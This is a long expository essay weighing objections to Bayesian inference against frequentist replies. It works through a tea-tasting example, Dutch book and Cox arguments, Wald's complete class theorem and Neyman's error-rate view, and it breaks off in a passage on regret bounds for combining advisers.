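# Is Bayesian inference wrong in principle? The main objections and the replies

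## Bayesian and frequentist inference, and what "wrong in principle" means

Bayesian inference is a way of learning from data that represents uncertainty by probabilities and revises them as data come in. It is named after Thomas Bayes, whose essay on the subject appeared in 1763. Its main rival is frequentist inference, also known as classical statistics, which Ronald Fisher, Jerzy Neyman, Egon Pearson and others developed in the first half of the twentieth century. Frequentist inference is mainly concerned with how often a statistical procedure would lead to error over many repetitions. Sprenger (2013), in *Bayesianism vs. Frequentism in Statistical Inference*, sums up the difference as one between the credibility of hypotheses and the reliability of procedures. Kadane (2020), in *Exploration of Old Ideas*, a Bayesian's critique of classical statistics, traces it to a choice about what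 to treat as fixed and what as random.

The two schools can interpret the same result very differently. In July 2012 CERN, the particle physics laboratory in Geneva, announced the discovery of the Higgs boson. Its statistical argument was that if no such particle existed, results so extreme would occur by chance only about once in two million times. This is a frequentist argument because it gives the probability of the data under a hypothesis, not the probability of the hypothesis itself. Sprenger recounts that the Bayesian statistician Tony O'Hagan wrote to colleagues to ask whether anyone had explained to the physicists "what bad science that is". O'Hagan thought such a strict standard made sense only if the particle had been extremely improbable beforehand, or if a false announcement would have been a catastrophe. His complaint was about the logic of the inference, so correct arithmetic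 could not answer it. Critics of Bayesian inference object to its logic in the same way.

### One set of data, two intervals

An example shows what each school does. A student claims to be able to tell by taste whether the milk or the tea went into a cup first. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistics* (2014) uses this version of Fisher's example.) An experimenter prepares 12 cups, tossing a fair coin to decide the order for each, and the student gets 9 right. We write θ for the student's chance of being right on any one cup and assume it is the same for every cup. A student who is only guessing has θ = 1/2. What can we infer about θ from the 12 results?

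A Bayesian starts from a *prior*, a probability distribution over the possible values of θ before the data are taken into account. The simplest choice is the uniform prior, which spreads probability evenly from 0 to 1, so that θ has a 10% chance of lying between 0.2 and 0.3 and the same chance of lying between 0.7 and 0.8. Next comes the *likelihood*, the probability that each value of θ gives to the data observed:

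220 × θ⁹ × (1 − θ)³

The number of orders in which nine right answers can fall among twelve is 220. With the data held fixed, the formula is a function of θ that peaks at 9/12, or 0.75. It is not a probability distribution over θ, because the area under the curve is 1/13 rather than 1. Multiplying it by the prior and rescaling the area to 1 gives the *posterior*, the distribution over θ after the data. Here the posterior is a Beta(10, 4) distribution. Its mean is 10/14, about 0.71, slightly closer to one half than the raw success rate. The posterior probability that the student does better than guessing is 95.4%. Cutting 2.5% of the probability off each end leaves a 95% *credible interval* from 0.462 to 0.909.

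To a frequentist, θ is an unknown constant and has no distribution. A hypothesis is either true or false, and doesn't occur with some frequency as a run of heads does. The frequentist asks which values of θ are reasonably compatible with the data. One standard method, which Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published in 1934, keeps every θ for which the probabilities of scoring 9 or more and of scoring 9 or less are both at least 2.5%. The resulting 95% *confidence interval* runs from 0.428, where the probability of 9 or more right answers is 2.5%, to 0.945, where the probability of 9 or fewer is 2.5%. The calculation assumes that the experimenter had decided on 12 cups in advance. If the plan had been to keep pouring until the third mistake, the same 12 answers would have a different p-value (the probability, under the guessing hypothesis, of a result at least this extreme).

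The two intervals look alike, and people often read them the same way, but they mean different things. The credible interval means that, given the model and the prior, this student's θ has a 95% probability of lying between 0.462 and 0.909. Intervals made this way need not contain the true value 95% of the time for every possible student. If θ is 0.96, for example, only 91.9% of repeated 12-cup tests analyzed with the uniform prior produce an interval that contains it. The coverage does average 95% over a population of students whose abilities are distributed according to the prior, though such a population may not exist.

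A confidence interval procedure guarantees a minimum *coverage*, the share of repeated samples in which the interval contains the true value. The Clopper–Pearson procedure has at least 95% coverage whatever the value of θ, and its coverage is 98.9% when θ = 0.96. This guarantee requires wider intervals, and the one for 9 out of 12 is about a sixth wider than the Bayesian interval.

A 95% confidence interval from 0.428 to 0.945 does not mean that θ has a 95% probability of lying in that range. Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2016), in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, call that reading the Fundamental Confidence Fallacy, and the Psychonomic Society's *Confidence intervals?* describes how hard researchers find it to give up. They reason that if 95% of all such intervals contain the true value, theirs must do so with probability 95%. Suppose, however, that every student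 in a room is guessing. About 96% of them will get a confidence interval that contains the true value, 1/2, but any student who scores 12 out of 12 will get an interval from 0.735 to 1, which does not contain it. The 96% is a rate for the whole room, and the experimenter can't draw a definite conclusion from it about a student with a particular score without also knowing something about the mix of students in the room, which is the kind of knowledge a prior is supposed to express.

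### Measuring evidence and checking a method

To compare two hypotheses, Bayesians often report a *Bayes factor*, the ratio of the data's probabilities under the two hypotheses. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by this number. For example, one hypothesis might be that a student has enough skill to be right three times in four, and the other that the student is guessing. If the student gets 9 out of 12 right, the Bayes factor for skill over guessing is 3⁹/2¹², or about 4.8. Someone who first thought guessing twice as probable as skill would end with odds of 2.4 to 1 in favour of skill, a probability of 71%.

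The Bayes factor depends on which hypothesis we compare with guessing. If that hypothesis treats all values of θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely, we have to average the likelihood over the whole range, including many values that fit the data poorly, and the Bayes factor drops to 1.4. So the prior can matter even to a Bayesian who reports only the strength of the evidence and leaves the starting odds to the reader.

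A forecaster is well *calibrated* if stated probabilities match how often the forecasts are right, so that it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. Calibration is different from *coherence*, which requires only that no combination of a person's beliefs or betting odds loses whatever happens. The statistician Larry Wasserman satirized the difference in a dialogue quoted in *Bayesian Flame*, a LessWrong post. A physicist named Pennypacker complains to a statistician that only 3% of thousands of 95% intervals contained the true values, and the statistician replies, "I guaranteed coherence not coverage!"

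An estimate or a posterior is *consistent* if it converges on the true value as data accumulate. The posterior in the tea example is consistent. Suppose a sceptic starts with a prior bunched tightly around 1/2, say Beta(30, 30). After 9 right out of 12, the sceptic's posterior mean is 0.54, while the uniform prior gives 0.71. After 900 out of 1,200, the two means are 0.74 and 0.75. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls this the "washing out" of priors, and Bayesians rely on it when critics call their results arbitrary. But the tea example has only one unknown number, and much of the argument about consistency concerns problems with infinitely many.

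### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Nobody disputes Bayes' theorem. The probability that a hypothesis h and data d are both true equals P(d | h) × P(h), and it also equals P(h | d) × P(d). Setting the two equal and dividing by P(d) gives

P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / P(d)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Bayes' theorem as a relation among probabilities and as "not subject to debate". Frequentists use it whenever the probabilities in it are frequencies. The philosopher Deborah Mayo, in *Comments on Wasserman's "what is Bayesian/frequentist inference?"* (2012), warns against counting every such use as a Bayesian success, because all of probability theory would then be Bayesian.

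Few people dispute that Bayesian methods are useful. Gelman (2008) points out in *Objections to Bayesian statistics* that even opponents accept them where the prior has a physical basis, as in genetics. For example, a woman whose mother carries one copy of the gene for haemophilia has a 1/2 probability of having inherited it. If she has, each of her sons has a 1/2 probability of having the disease. If she has two sons and both are healthy, the probability that she is a carrier falls to 1/5. Frequentists don't object to this calculation, because the prior of 1/2 comes from the mechanism of inheritance.

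The dispute is about a third claim, that rational belief must follow Bayes' rule. The rule looks like the theorem, but it is a norm for changing one's beliefs. A person who learns d, and nothing else, should make their new probability for h equal to their old probability for h given d. This norm relies on another, that degrees of belief should be probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* calls these the two core norms of the Bayesian view. Its defenders argue for them partly on the grounds that a bettor who breaks them can face a sure loss. A critic can accept the theorem and still reject either norm, for instance by denying that anyone has, or should have, a probability for the general theory of relativity.

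The blogger nostalgebraist (2017) draws much the same line between "weak" Bayesianism, which holds that Bayesian methods are very often the right tool, and "strong" Bayesianism, which holds that they are the single correct way to do science and inductive inference in general. Nostalgebraist thinks the weak claim "may well be true" and the strong one is "dead wrong". Some readers replied that hardly anyone holds the strong view in that form. They are partly right, since few people try to run their lives by explicit priors. But the claim that Bayes' rule sets the standard by which other reasoning succeeds or fails has serious defenders, and an objection in principle has to answer that claim.

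"In principle" therefore excludes many criticisms of Bayesian statistics. In a 2008 article, Gelman, himself a Bayesian, wrote in the voice of an imaginary opponent, whose objections include that analysts pick priors for mathematical convenience and that nobody can be sure their computer simulations have converged. Careful analysts with faster computers could in time answer both. An objection in principle would still stand if computing power were unlimited and the analyst made no mistakes. The distinction is not perfectly sharp. nostalgebraist argues that putting a real problem into Bayesian form, with every hypothesis and every logical relation between hypotheses written down, itself takes work, which we cannot simply assume away in a theory of good reasoning.

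### Whose prior?

Bayesians disagree about where priors come from. *Subjective* Bayesians, such as Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage, hold that any coherent prior is permissible. On this view, the sceptic with the Beta(30, 30) prior and the colleague with the uniform prior may both be perfectly rational. *Objective* Bayesians, such as Harold Jeffreys and E. T. Jaynes, want further rules, so that people with the same information start from the same prior. The best known is the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when there is no reason to favour one over another.

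An objection to the subjective school may not apply to the objective school, and vice versa. Fisher dismissed degrees of belief as "mere psychological tendencies" with no place in science. According to Sprenger, Fisher thought that scientists rarely have the information to justify a particular prior, not that Bayesian reasoning is logically invalid. That is mainly a problem for the subjective school, and the objective school exists largely to solve it. But the objective school then has to show that its rules pick out a single prior, which is also difficult. Some Bayesians refuse to choose between the schools. Gelman, in *Against overly restrictive definitions* (2014), says that the probabilities in a Bayesian analysis are no more subjective than the normal distributions and logistic regressions in frequentist textbooks.

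### The objections and the four positions

Most objections that apply to both schools are of three kinds. The first is that Bayesian inference ignores relevant information. The posterior depends on the data only through the likelihood, so anything that doesn't change the likelihood's shape has no effect on the analysis. This can include the experimenter's reason for stopping or the known probabilities with which people were sampled. Bayesians who accept the likelihood principle reply that these things were never evidence about the parameter. The principle says that all the evidence an experiment gives about a parameter is in the likelihood of the observed data.

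Other critics say that Bayesian inference can fail to reach the truth. A posterior may settle on a wrong answer no matter how much data is collected, or it may regularly give high probability to false claims. Theorems support this worry, and Pennypacker's physics is a comic version of it.

The remaining objection is that probability is the wrong measure of evidence. The probabilities of a claim and its negation must add up to one, so lowering one raises the other, even when there is almost no evidence for either. Before the first cup, the uniform prior gives the student a probability of one half of being right. An experimenter who has already watched the student get 500 cups right out of 1,000 also gives a probability of one half for the next cup. Critics think a proper measure of evidence should distinguish these two states. Bayesians reply that their theory does, because ten right answers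 in a row would raise the first probability to 0.92 and the second only to 0.505. The two sides disagree about whether this difference in updating captures the difference in evidence or is only one of its effects.

Views on these objections fall into roughly four groups. Committed Bayesians hold that rational belief must be a probability distribution revised by Bayes' rule. For Dennis Lindley, this meant "a drastic change in the way that you think about statistical methods" (quoted in Mayo, *Dennis Lindley's "Philosophy of Statistics"*, 2012). Frequentists judge a method by its error rates and assign probability, in Mayo's phrase, to "statistical methods, not statistical hypotheses". Some statisticians take a position in between. Gelman, for example, uses Bayesian models every day but objects to the "ideology" that surrounds them in *What's wrong with Bayes* (2019). Finally, some philosophers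 hold that the support evidence gives to a hypothesis is not a probability of any kind, so a Bayesian calculation would not measure that support even with a faultless prior.

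## The Bayesian case: consistent belief requires a prior and Bayes' rule

The committed Bayesian's case rests on a few theorems. Each starts from a requirement that looks modest, such as refusing bets that are certain to lose. Depending on the theorem, it follows that a person's beliefs must be probabilities, that the person must revise them by Bayes' rule, or that any good statistical procedure amounts to starting from some prior.

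### Beliefs that guarantee a loss

Frank Ramsey, in an essay of 1926, and Bruno de Finetti, in 1937, used bets to argue that degrees of belief should follow the rules of probability. Suppose Ruth believes to degree 0.60 that it will rain tomorrow and to degree 0.60 that it will stay dry. If she acts on her beliefs, she should accept 0.60 as a fair price, whether buying or selling, for a ticket that pays 1 if it rains, and the same for a ticket that pays 1 if it doesn't. If a bookmaker sells her both tickets, she pays 1.20 and collects 1, so she loses 0.20 whatever the weather. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book. If her two prices had been 0.40, the bookmaker could have bought both tickets from her for 0.80 and collected 1, so she avoids a sure loss only if her prices add up to 1.

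A bookmaker can guarantee a loss for anyone whose prices break any of the basic rules of probability, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* describes the bets that do it. For example, if a football fan's prices for "we win" and "we draw" don't add up to the fan's price for "we win or draw", the bookmaker buys whichever is cheaper from the fan, the pair or the combined ticket, and sells the fan the other. In 1955 Lehman and Kemeny independently proved the converse, that if someone's prices obey the rules, no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss. The argument needs the converse because otherwise people who obey the rules might face a guaranteed loss too.

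This argument is weak as advice about money, because Ruth can decline to bet. She could even profit if a muddled bookmaker bought both tickets from her at 0.60 each, a possibility that the philosopher Alan Hájek calls a "Czech book". Ramsey seems to have been more concerned with consistency. He wrote that the choices of a person who broke the laws of probability would depend on the form in which the options were offered, "which would be absurd". Ruth's valuations are inconsistent even if she never bets, because she values the two tickets at 1.20 in total when together they are certain to pay exactly 1.

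This version still assumes that someone who finds two bets fair separately must find them fair together, and one can deny that. A person with 4 dollars who needs 2 for the bus might happily risk 2 on either bet but refuse to risk all 4 on both. Bayesians usually answer by counting payoffs in utility instead of dollars. Mathematics is a harder problem for them. The rules of probability give every logical truth a probability of 1, so a person who hasn't heard that Fermat's Last Theorem has been proved, and is only fairly confident of it, breaks the rules, though it is hard to call that person unreasonable.

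The argument proves that someone who values bets by their expected payoff, and whose beliefs aren't probabilities, has contradictory valuations. But it hardly limits which probabilities they can have. Ruth would be coherent if she assigned 0.60 to rain and 0.40 to no rain, and just as coherent if she assigned 0.999 to rain in the middle of the Sahara.

### Changing one's mind

Nothing so far stops Ruth from holding one coherent set of beliefs today and an unrelated one tomorrow. Bayes' rule needs a separate argument, which the philosopher David Lewis devised and Paul Teller first reported in 1973.

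Suppose that Ruth gives a probability of 0.5 to clouds in the morning and 0.4 to clouds followed by rain. Her probability of rain given clouds is then 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. She plans, however, to move only to 0.6 if she sees clouds. The bookmaker knows this and sells her three tickets tonight, each at a price she considers fair:

- for 0.40, a ticket that pays 1 if there are clouds and then rain;
- for 0.40, a ticket that pays 0.80 if the morning is clear;
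- for 0.10, a ticket that pays 0.20 if the morning is cloudy.

She has paid 0.90. If the morning is clear, she collects 0.80. If it is cloudy, she collects 0.20 on the third ticket and sells the first back to the bookmaker for 0.60, which is what she now thinks it is worth. That also comes to 0.80, so she loses 0.10 either way.

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen pointed out that the bookmaker has to know Ruth's plan. If she has no plan, and finds in the morning that 0.6 seems right to her, nobody could have arranged bets that were sure to beat her. The argument is therefore a reason not to commit in advance to a different rule, but it doesn't show that everyone must follow Bayes' rule. J. Dmitri Gallow adds in a 2019 paper (abstract on PhilArchive) that the theorem needs non-trivial assumptions about what evidence might arrive. In Ruth's case, the assumption is that the morning could only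 be cloudy or clear.

Betting arguments of this type may also prove too much. A bookmaker can use a similar strategy against anyone who distrusts their own future opinions, and sometimes that distrust is warranted. In an example from David Christensen, a man has taken a drug that will convince him within the hour that he can fly. He would be foolish to conclude now that he will probably be able to fly. Defenders of Bayes' rule have to explain why a sure loss over time shows a fault in Ruth but not in him. The philosopher Briggs suggests that he shows only self-doubt while Ruth is inconsistent, but doesn't define this kind of inconsistency precisely.

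Some philosophers now leave out the bets and measure how far beliefs are from the truth, counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0. By squared distance, Ruth's original pair of beliefs scores 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whether or not it rains. Believing each claim to degree 0.50 would score 0.50 in either case, which is closer to the truth. Costa (2025), in *From Hume to Jaynes*, credits James Joyce and Richard Pettigrew with developing this kind of argument, and Hilary Greaves and David Wallace with a proof that revising by Bayes' rule maximizes expected accuracy. The expectation uses the person's current probabilities, even if they are mistaken.

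### Cox's theorem

In 1946 the physicist Richard Cox published an argument that uses neither bets nor scores. He assumed that a real number measures how plausible one claim is given another. He also assumed that the plausibility of "not A" depends only on the plausibility of A, and that the plausibility of "A and B" depends only on how plausible B is and how plausible A is once we know B. For example, if we know how plausible clouds are and how plausible rain is given clouds, we can work out how plausible it is that there are both clouds and rain.

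Let F(x, y) be the rule that combines the two numbers. With three claims, we can first join A with B and then add C, or first join B with C and then add A. The plausibility of all three should be the same either way, so F has to satisfy

F(F(x, y), z) = F(x, F(y, z))

If F is also smooth and increasing, it must be equivalent to multiplication on a suitably chosen scale. On that scale, the plausibility of "A and B" is the product of two numbers, as in probability theory. The assumption about "not A" similarly leads to additivity, and Bayes' theorem follows from the product rule.

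Jaynes made this result the foundation of his view that probability theory extends logic to incomplete information. In *What's wrong with Bayesian methods?* (1984), he called it "not an opinion, but a theorem" that rules for reasoning with real-number plausibilities are either equivalent to the rules of probability or inconsistent. By inconsistent he meant that two permitted ways of doing the same calculation could give different answers.

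Cox's theorem is false as stated. *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine* (Halpern 2011, first presented in 1996) constructs a measure of plausibility on a finite set of possibilities that meets Cox's conditions, and even stronger ones, but cannot be rescaled into a probability. The counterexample is possible because a finite set gives rise to only finitely many plausibilities. With a fair six-sided die, for example, the probability of one event given another can take just 13 values. Cox's proof needs the two ways of joining three claims to agree for all numbers, but his conditions guarantee this only for the numbers that actually occur.

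This was especially awkward for Jaynes, who, according to *Cox's Theorem and the Jaynesian Interpretation of Probability* (2015), was interested only in mathematics involving finite sets. The paper describes several repairs, including one in which the logician Jeff Paris assumes that plausibilities are dense. Roughly, this means there are always claims whose plausibilities are as close as we like to any numbers we name. A Bayesian can defend this assumption by imagining a long series of coin tosses alongside the real problem, since the tosses supply claims of every plausibility we might need. But as Halpern noted in *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, the assumption excludes anyone whose beliefs come in only finitely many grades.

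A repaired version of Cox's theorem shows that if a single number measures plausibility, and the numbers combine as he required, they can be rescaled into probabilities. Someone who thinks we need two numbers, one for the evidence in favour of a claim and one for the evidence against it, will reject the first assumption, so the argument doesn't apply to their view.

### Savage's axioms

Leonard Savage derived probabilities from preferences. *The Bayesian Way* (Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes, 2025) sets out five axioms in this tradition, taken from José Bernardo and Adrian Smith. Some outcomes must be better than others, and a person must be able to compare simple gambles on them. Preferences must be transitive, and new information must not reverse a preference between two certain outcomes. The last two axioms provide a scale for measuring probability. For example, we might let Ruth choose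 between winning a prize if it rains and winning the same prize if she draws a red ball from an urn of 100 balls. If she is indifferent when 60 of the balls are red, her probability of rain is 0.6.

Anyone who satisfies the axioms chooses as if they maximized expected utility, assigned a definite probability to every event, and updated on evidence by Bayes' rule. Savage also proposed the "sure-thing principle", and Rougier (2017) gives a statistical version in *Theory of Inference*. If we would draw the same conclusion about one quantity whatever the value of a second, then not knowing the second shouldn't stop us from drawing it. Most people find that self-evident, but the measuring axioms are much easier to doubt. If Ruth can't choose when the number of red balls is anywhere between 40 and 70, she violates them, although her hesitation might fairly reflect how little she knows.

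### Wald's complete class theorem

Frequentists have reason to take Abraham Wald's 1940s theorem more seriously, because Wald judged procedures by their average errors. A sharply critical forum post, *Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian*, calls this kind of result "by far the best argument a Bayesian has to offer".

We can see the idea with an example that Sewell (2024), in *Hypothesis testing and confidence sets*, uses for another purpose. Someone rolls either a 12-sided or a 20-sided die out of sight and tells us the number, and we have to say which die it was. Consider two rules:

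- Answer "12-sided" for rolls up to 12 and "20-sided" for higher ones. This is never wrong about the 12-sided die and wrong 60% of the time about the other.
- Answer "20-sided" whatever the roll. This is always wrong about the 12-sided die and never wrong about the other.

Neither rule beats the other for both dice. Statisticians call a rule *admissible* if no other rule does at least as well in every possible situation and better in some. Both rules are admissible. Always answering "12-sided" is not admissible, because the first rule does equally well with the 12-sided die and better with the 20-sided one.

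Let p be the prior probability that the die is 12-sided. The first rule's average error is 0.6 × (1 − p) and the second's is p, so the first is better if p is above 3/8 and the second if p is below. At 3/8 they tie with each other and with every admissible compromise between them, such as answering "12-sided" only for rolls up to 6. Each admissible rule therefore has the lowest average error for some prior, which makes it a *Bayes rule*.

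Wald proved that under certain conditions every admissible rule is a Bayes rule or a limit of Bayes rules. Two typical conditions, according to the forum post, are that the possible parameter values form a compact set, such as the range from 0 to 1 with its endpoints, and that the loss is convex, as squared error is. Some familiar methods are covered only as limits. In the tea example, a Beta(a, a) prior and 9 right answers out of 12 give an estimate of (9 + a)/(12 + 2a). As a shrinks to zero, this estimate approaches the plain success rate of 9/12, but the prior in the limit is improper.

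So where these conditions hold, a frequentist who uses an admissible rule is doing what some Bayesian would do, or very nearly so. But that Bayesian's prior may be foolish. For example, one estimator always gives 0.5, whatever the student does with the cups. If the student is guessing, this estimator has no error. A guessing student might get any score from 0 to 12, so an estimator that gives a different answer for any of those scores has some error on average. No other estimator is at least as good everywhere, so the constant estimator is admissible. It is also a Bayes rule, for the dogmatic prior that puts all its probability on 0.5.

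After 900 right answers out of 1,200, the estimate is still 0.5. With 12 cups, its average squared error is smaller than the success rate's if θ is between about 0.36 and 0.64. If θ is 0.9, its squared error is 0.16, while the success rate's average squared error is 0.0075.

### Some prior, but which?

Critics object that all of these theorems require a prior but provide no way to tell a good one from a terrible one. *Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian* replies to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality who holds that reasoning works only insofar as it approximates an ideal Bayesian's. The post argues that we should first want a reasoner to approach the truth and be well calibrated, and that a method can do both without being coherent. Yudkowsky compares the ideal Bayesian to a Carnot engine, which sets the theoretical limit on the efficiency of heat engines, but the comparison fails if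 other methods of reasoning can match or beat the ideal Bayesian.

One of the post's counterexamples is ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a line to data. Because it is unbiased, meaning that its errors average out to zero, it can't be the Bayes estimate for any proper prior. This counterexample is weaker than it looks, because a wide enough prior comes as close to least squares as we like, as the post admits. The post also objects that coherence is all or nothing, so someone who is approximately Bayesian is still incoherent. That seems unfair, since in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person who gives 0.51 to a claim and 0.51 to its negation loses 0.02 to the bookmaker, a tenth of what Ruth lost. The main complaint is harder to answer, because the dogmatic Bayesian who always says 0.5 passes every test of coherence.

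Bayesians generally agree that the theorems don't determine the prior. It has to come from what a person knows about the problem, just as the premises of a deductive argument come from outside logic. Jaynes saw a prior as a summary of that knowledge. When the statistician George Barnard complained that nobody could check a prior by experiment, Jaynes replied that trying to do so would be like experimenting on a dog to find out whether a boy loves it.

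Bayesians add that other methods also depend on priors but leave them unstated. For example, the Clopper–Pearson interval for 9 right answers out of 12 runs from 0.428 to 0.945. A Bayesian gets the same lower limit from a Beta(0, 1) prior, which leans heavily towards low ability, and the same upper limit from a Beta(1, 0) prior, which leans just as heavily towards high ability.

In 1976 Jaynes proved more generally that for a location or scale parameter, such as the centre or spread of a set of measurements, the best confidence interval is identical to the Bayesian interval from a default prior due to Harold Jeffreys. He conjectured that every procedure frequentists find fully satisfactory follows from Bayesian inference with a prior of this sort. (Whether such priors express ignorance is a separate dispute.) A frequentist can reply that the priors are acceptable because they give intervals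 with the right coverage. The mathematics is the same on both readings, so it can't settle which approach justifies the other.

### The charge in reverse

Sewell, whose paper first appeared in 2021, argues that frequentist tests and confidence sets are "wrong in principle". Sewell requires the solution to an inference problem to be a probability distribution over the unknowns that is consistent with the likelihood. Any such solution is Bayesian for some prior, so frequentist methods fail by definition. Sewell expects readers to find this too strict and offers seven weaker criteria. One is that we should never be surer that the Queen is in Buckingham Palace than that she is in London. Another is that our verdict on one coin shouldn't change because we also tossed twenty unrelated coins. A third, similar to the likelihood principle, is that the experimenter's intentions shouldn't affect our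 conclusions. Bayesian inference satisfies all seven, and Sewell gives examples in which frequentist tests violate each of them.

With the two dice, a valid frequentist test can lead to an impossible conclusion. A Bayesian who starts with equal probabilities gives the 12-sided die a probability of 5/8 after any roll up to 12, and zero after a higher one. A frequentist who tests the hypothesis that the die has 20 sides must choose in advance which rolls will count against it. At the 5% level, these rolls can have a total probability of at most 5% under that hypothesis. A 20 has a probability of exactly 5%, so a test that rejects the 20-sided die only on a roll of 20 is valid. The frequentist who rolls a 20 would then conclude with 95% confidence that the die has 12 sides, although a 12-sided die cannot roll a 20.

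No competent frequentist would use that test, because it could never detect the 12-sided die. A more sensible test treats all rolls up to 12 alike and gives 40% confidence in the 12-sided die after any of them. Sewell finds this unreasonable too, since such a roll should make the 12-sided die the more likely one. But examples like this show only that frequentist confidence doesn't behave like a degree of belief, which Neyman would have readily accepted. They are a bigger problem for the many researchers who interpret confidence that way.

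Sewell also claims that Bayesian methods bring large practical savings. In one scenario, a factory must show that each of 224 aspects of its product meets a standard of 97.5% reliability when dropped. To give a good factory a 99% chance of passing, the frequentist test takes between 6 million and 200 million drops, while the Bayesian test takes fewer than 60,000. The comparison is not quite like for like, because the frequentist test uses a fixed number of drops and limits how often a factory just below the standard can pass, and the Bayesian test doesn't guarantee such a limit.

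Sewell answers the complaint that Bayesian results depend on the prior with "and so they should". If we have no data, what we know afterwards can only be what we knew before. Where a regulator and a manufacturer disagree about the prior, Sewell proposes using the data to choose between their priors. The tea example shows how this could work. A result of 9 right answers out of 12 is only 1.2 times as probable under the uniform prior as under the sceptic's Beta(30, 30) prior, but a result of 900 out of 1,200 is about 440 times as probable. But this method can only compare the priors on offer. If one party is certain that θ is 0.5 and the other is certain that it is 0.6, those 900 right answers will overwhelmingly favour 0.6, even though the proportion of right answers is 0.75.

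## The frequentist case: a method is judged by how often it errs

If we can use data only to choose among the priors people propose, a bad prior can distort the posterior without anyone noticing. Frequentists therefore base their trust in a result on the reliability of the procedure that produced it.

### No mechanism, no prior

Neyman set out the theory of confidence intervals in *Outline of a Theory of Statistical Estimation* (1937). He argued there that Bayes' theorem is rarely much help in estimating an unknown quantity, because the quantity is usually a constant, which has no probability distribution, and when it does have a distribution, we seldom know it. He compared an unknown constant to the thousandth decimal of π. He didn't know that digit, but no random experiment could change it, so he held that the probability of its being a 9 was either 0 or 1.

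Forty years later, Neyman (1977), in *Frequentist Probability and Frequentist Statistics*, described two problems that look identical when written down. In one, a government surveys a random sample of farms to estimate a national average. Only the sampling is random. The true average is fixed, so there is nothing for a prior to describe. Some survey methods, such as the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which weights each farm by the inverse of its chance of selection, need no randomness except the sampling. In the other problem, a clinic measures the blood sugar of thousands of patients a year. Each patient's true level comes from a population of levels, and if the clinic knew how these were distributed, Neyman would happily use Bayes' theorem to improve every estimate. But the clinic has only measurements with errors, and he thought it "quite a problem" to work back from them to the distribution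 of true levels.

Where there is no such prior, Neyman offered a rule for what to assert. A statistician who always reports 99% confidence intervals will be right about 99% of the time in the long run, provided the models are correct. The problems can all be different. Neyman was annoyed by the common remark that error rates mean something only if we repeat the same experiment. He pointed out that one could test hypotheses about astronomy, highway traffic and radiation biology in turn and still err at the average of the chosen rates. He called following such a rule "inductive behavior", in contrast to Fisher's "inductive reasoning".

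The rule still leaves choices to the user. When a laboratory tests whether a food additive causes cancer, the manufacturer most wants to avoid condemning a harmless additive, while the consumer most wants to avoid approving a dangerous one. Neyman acknowledged that deciding which error matters more is subjective. Sprenger (2017), in *The Objectivity of Subjective Bayesianism*, uses choices like this against David Cox and Deborah Mayo, who had complained that personal probabilities don't provide "evidence of a public and objective kind". His example is the psychologist Daryl Bem's experiments, which reported evidence that people can sense the future. Most results were significant at the 5% level if only success above chance counted as evidence, but critics insisted on counting deviations in both directions, which weakened the findings. Sprenger is right that frequentists need judgment too,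 but a frequentist can answer that once the test is fixed, its error rate doesn't depend on anyone's opinion about precognition.

### Every possible truth, or an average over them

Suppose 100 people try a sleeping pill. The extra sleep they get varies from person to person with a standard deviation of one hour, so their average has a standard error of 0.1 hours, or six minutes. We want to know μ, the pill's true average effect. A frequentist's 95% interval extends 0.196 hours on either side of the observed average.

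A sceptical Bayesian might start from a normal prior for μ centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 0.1 hours. The resulting 95% credible interval is centred on half the observed average and extends only 0.139 hours each way. If nature drew the effects of pills from this prior, the interval would contain the true value 95% of the time. For any particular pill, its coverage depends on μ:

| True effect μ (hours) | Coverage of the credible interval | Coverage of the confidence interval |
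|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 95% |
| 0.1 | 96% | 95% |
| 0.2 | 78% | 95% |
| 0.3 | 41% | 95% |
| 0.4 | 11% | 95% |

This needn't worry the Bayesian, who expects only about one pill in 740 to have an effect of 0.3 hours or more. But nobody drew this pill from such a population. As in the tea example, the frequentist accepts a wider interval to guarantee the coverage whatever μ is.

The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt defends guarantees of this kind in *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics*. He compares worrying about Dutch books to asking a trader whose program is about to make thousands of dollars to stop and check that no subset of the trades loses money. His answer to Wald's theorem is more substantial. He says Bayes rules are local optima, in that no other rule beats them everywhere, but a local optimum can be terrible. He would rather have a rule that is close to the best overall,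 even if some other rule improves on it slightly.

One way to find a good rule is to compare worst cases. In the tea example, the estimator that always gives 0.5 is admissible, but its squared error reaches 0.25 if the student is always right or always wrong. The success rate's average squared error never exceeds 0.021. The lowest maximum that any estimator can achieve is 0.0125, and we reach it by adding 1.73 to the number of right answers and dividing by 15.46.

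This is also the Bayes estimate for a Beta(1.73, 1.73) prior. The worst-case criterion therefore picks out a prior, which coherence could not do. But if the experimenter had planned 1,200 cups instead of 12, the same criterion would give a Beta(17.3, 17.3) prior, which is far more tightly concentrated around one half. An opinion of a student should not depend on the number of cups planned. The prior is there to control the error, and a committed Bayesian could not accept it as a statement of belief.

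### A billion advisers

The guarantees so far hold for every value of the parameter, but only if the model is right. Steinhardt's favourite example needs no model. A bettor on horse races can see what a large number of advisers are betting before each race. One method is guaranteed to do almost as well as the best adviser, though no method can guarantee good bets, because all the advisers may bet badly. The difference between the bettor's total penalty and the best adviser's is called *regret*.

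The standard method starts by giving every adviser a weight of 1. Before each race the bettor divides the stake among the advisers' bets in proportion to their weights. Afterwards the bettor multiplies each adviser's weight by e^(−ηp), where p is that adviser's penalty in the race, on a scale from 0 to 1, and η is a small fixed number. If the best adviser's penalties add up to L, that adviser ends with a weight of e^(−ηL), and the total weight of all the advisers can't be less than this. But whenever the bettor does badly, the total weight falls. The bettor's penalties therefore can't run far ahead of L. With N advisers, T races and a suitable η, the mathematics gives

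regret ≤ √(T × ln N / 2)

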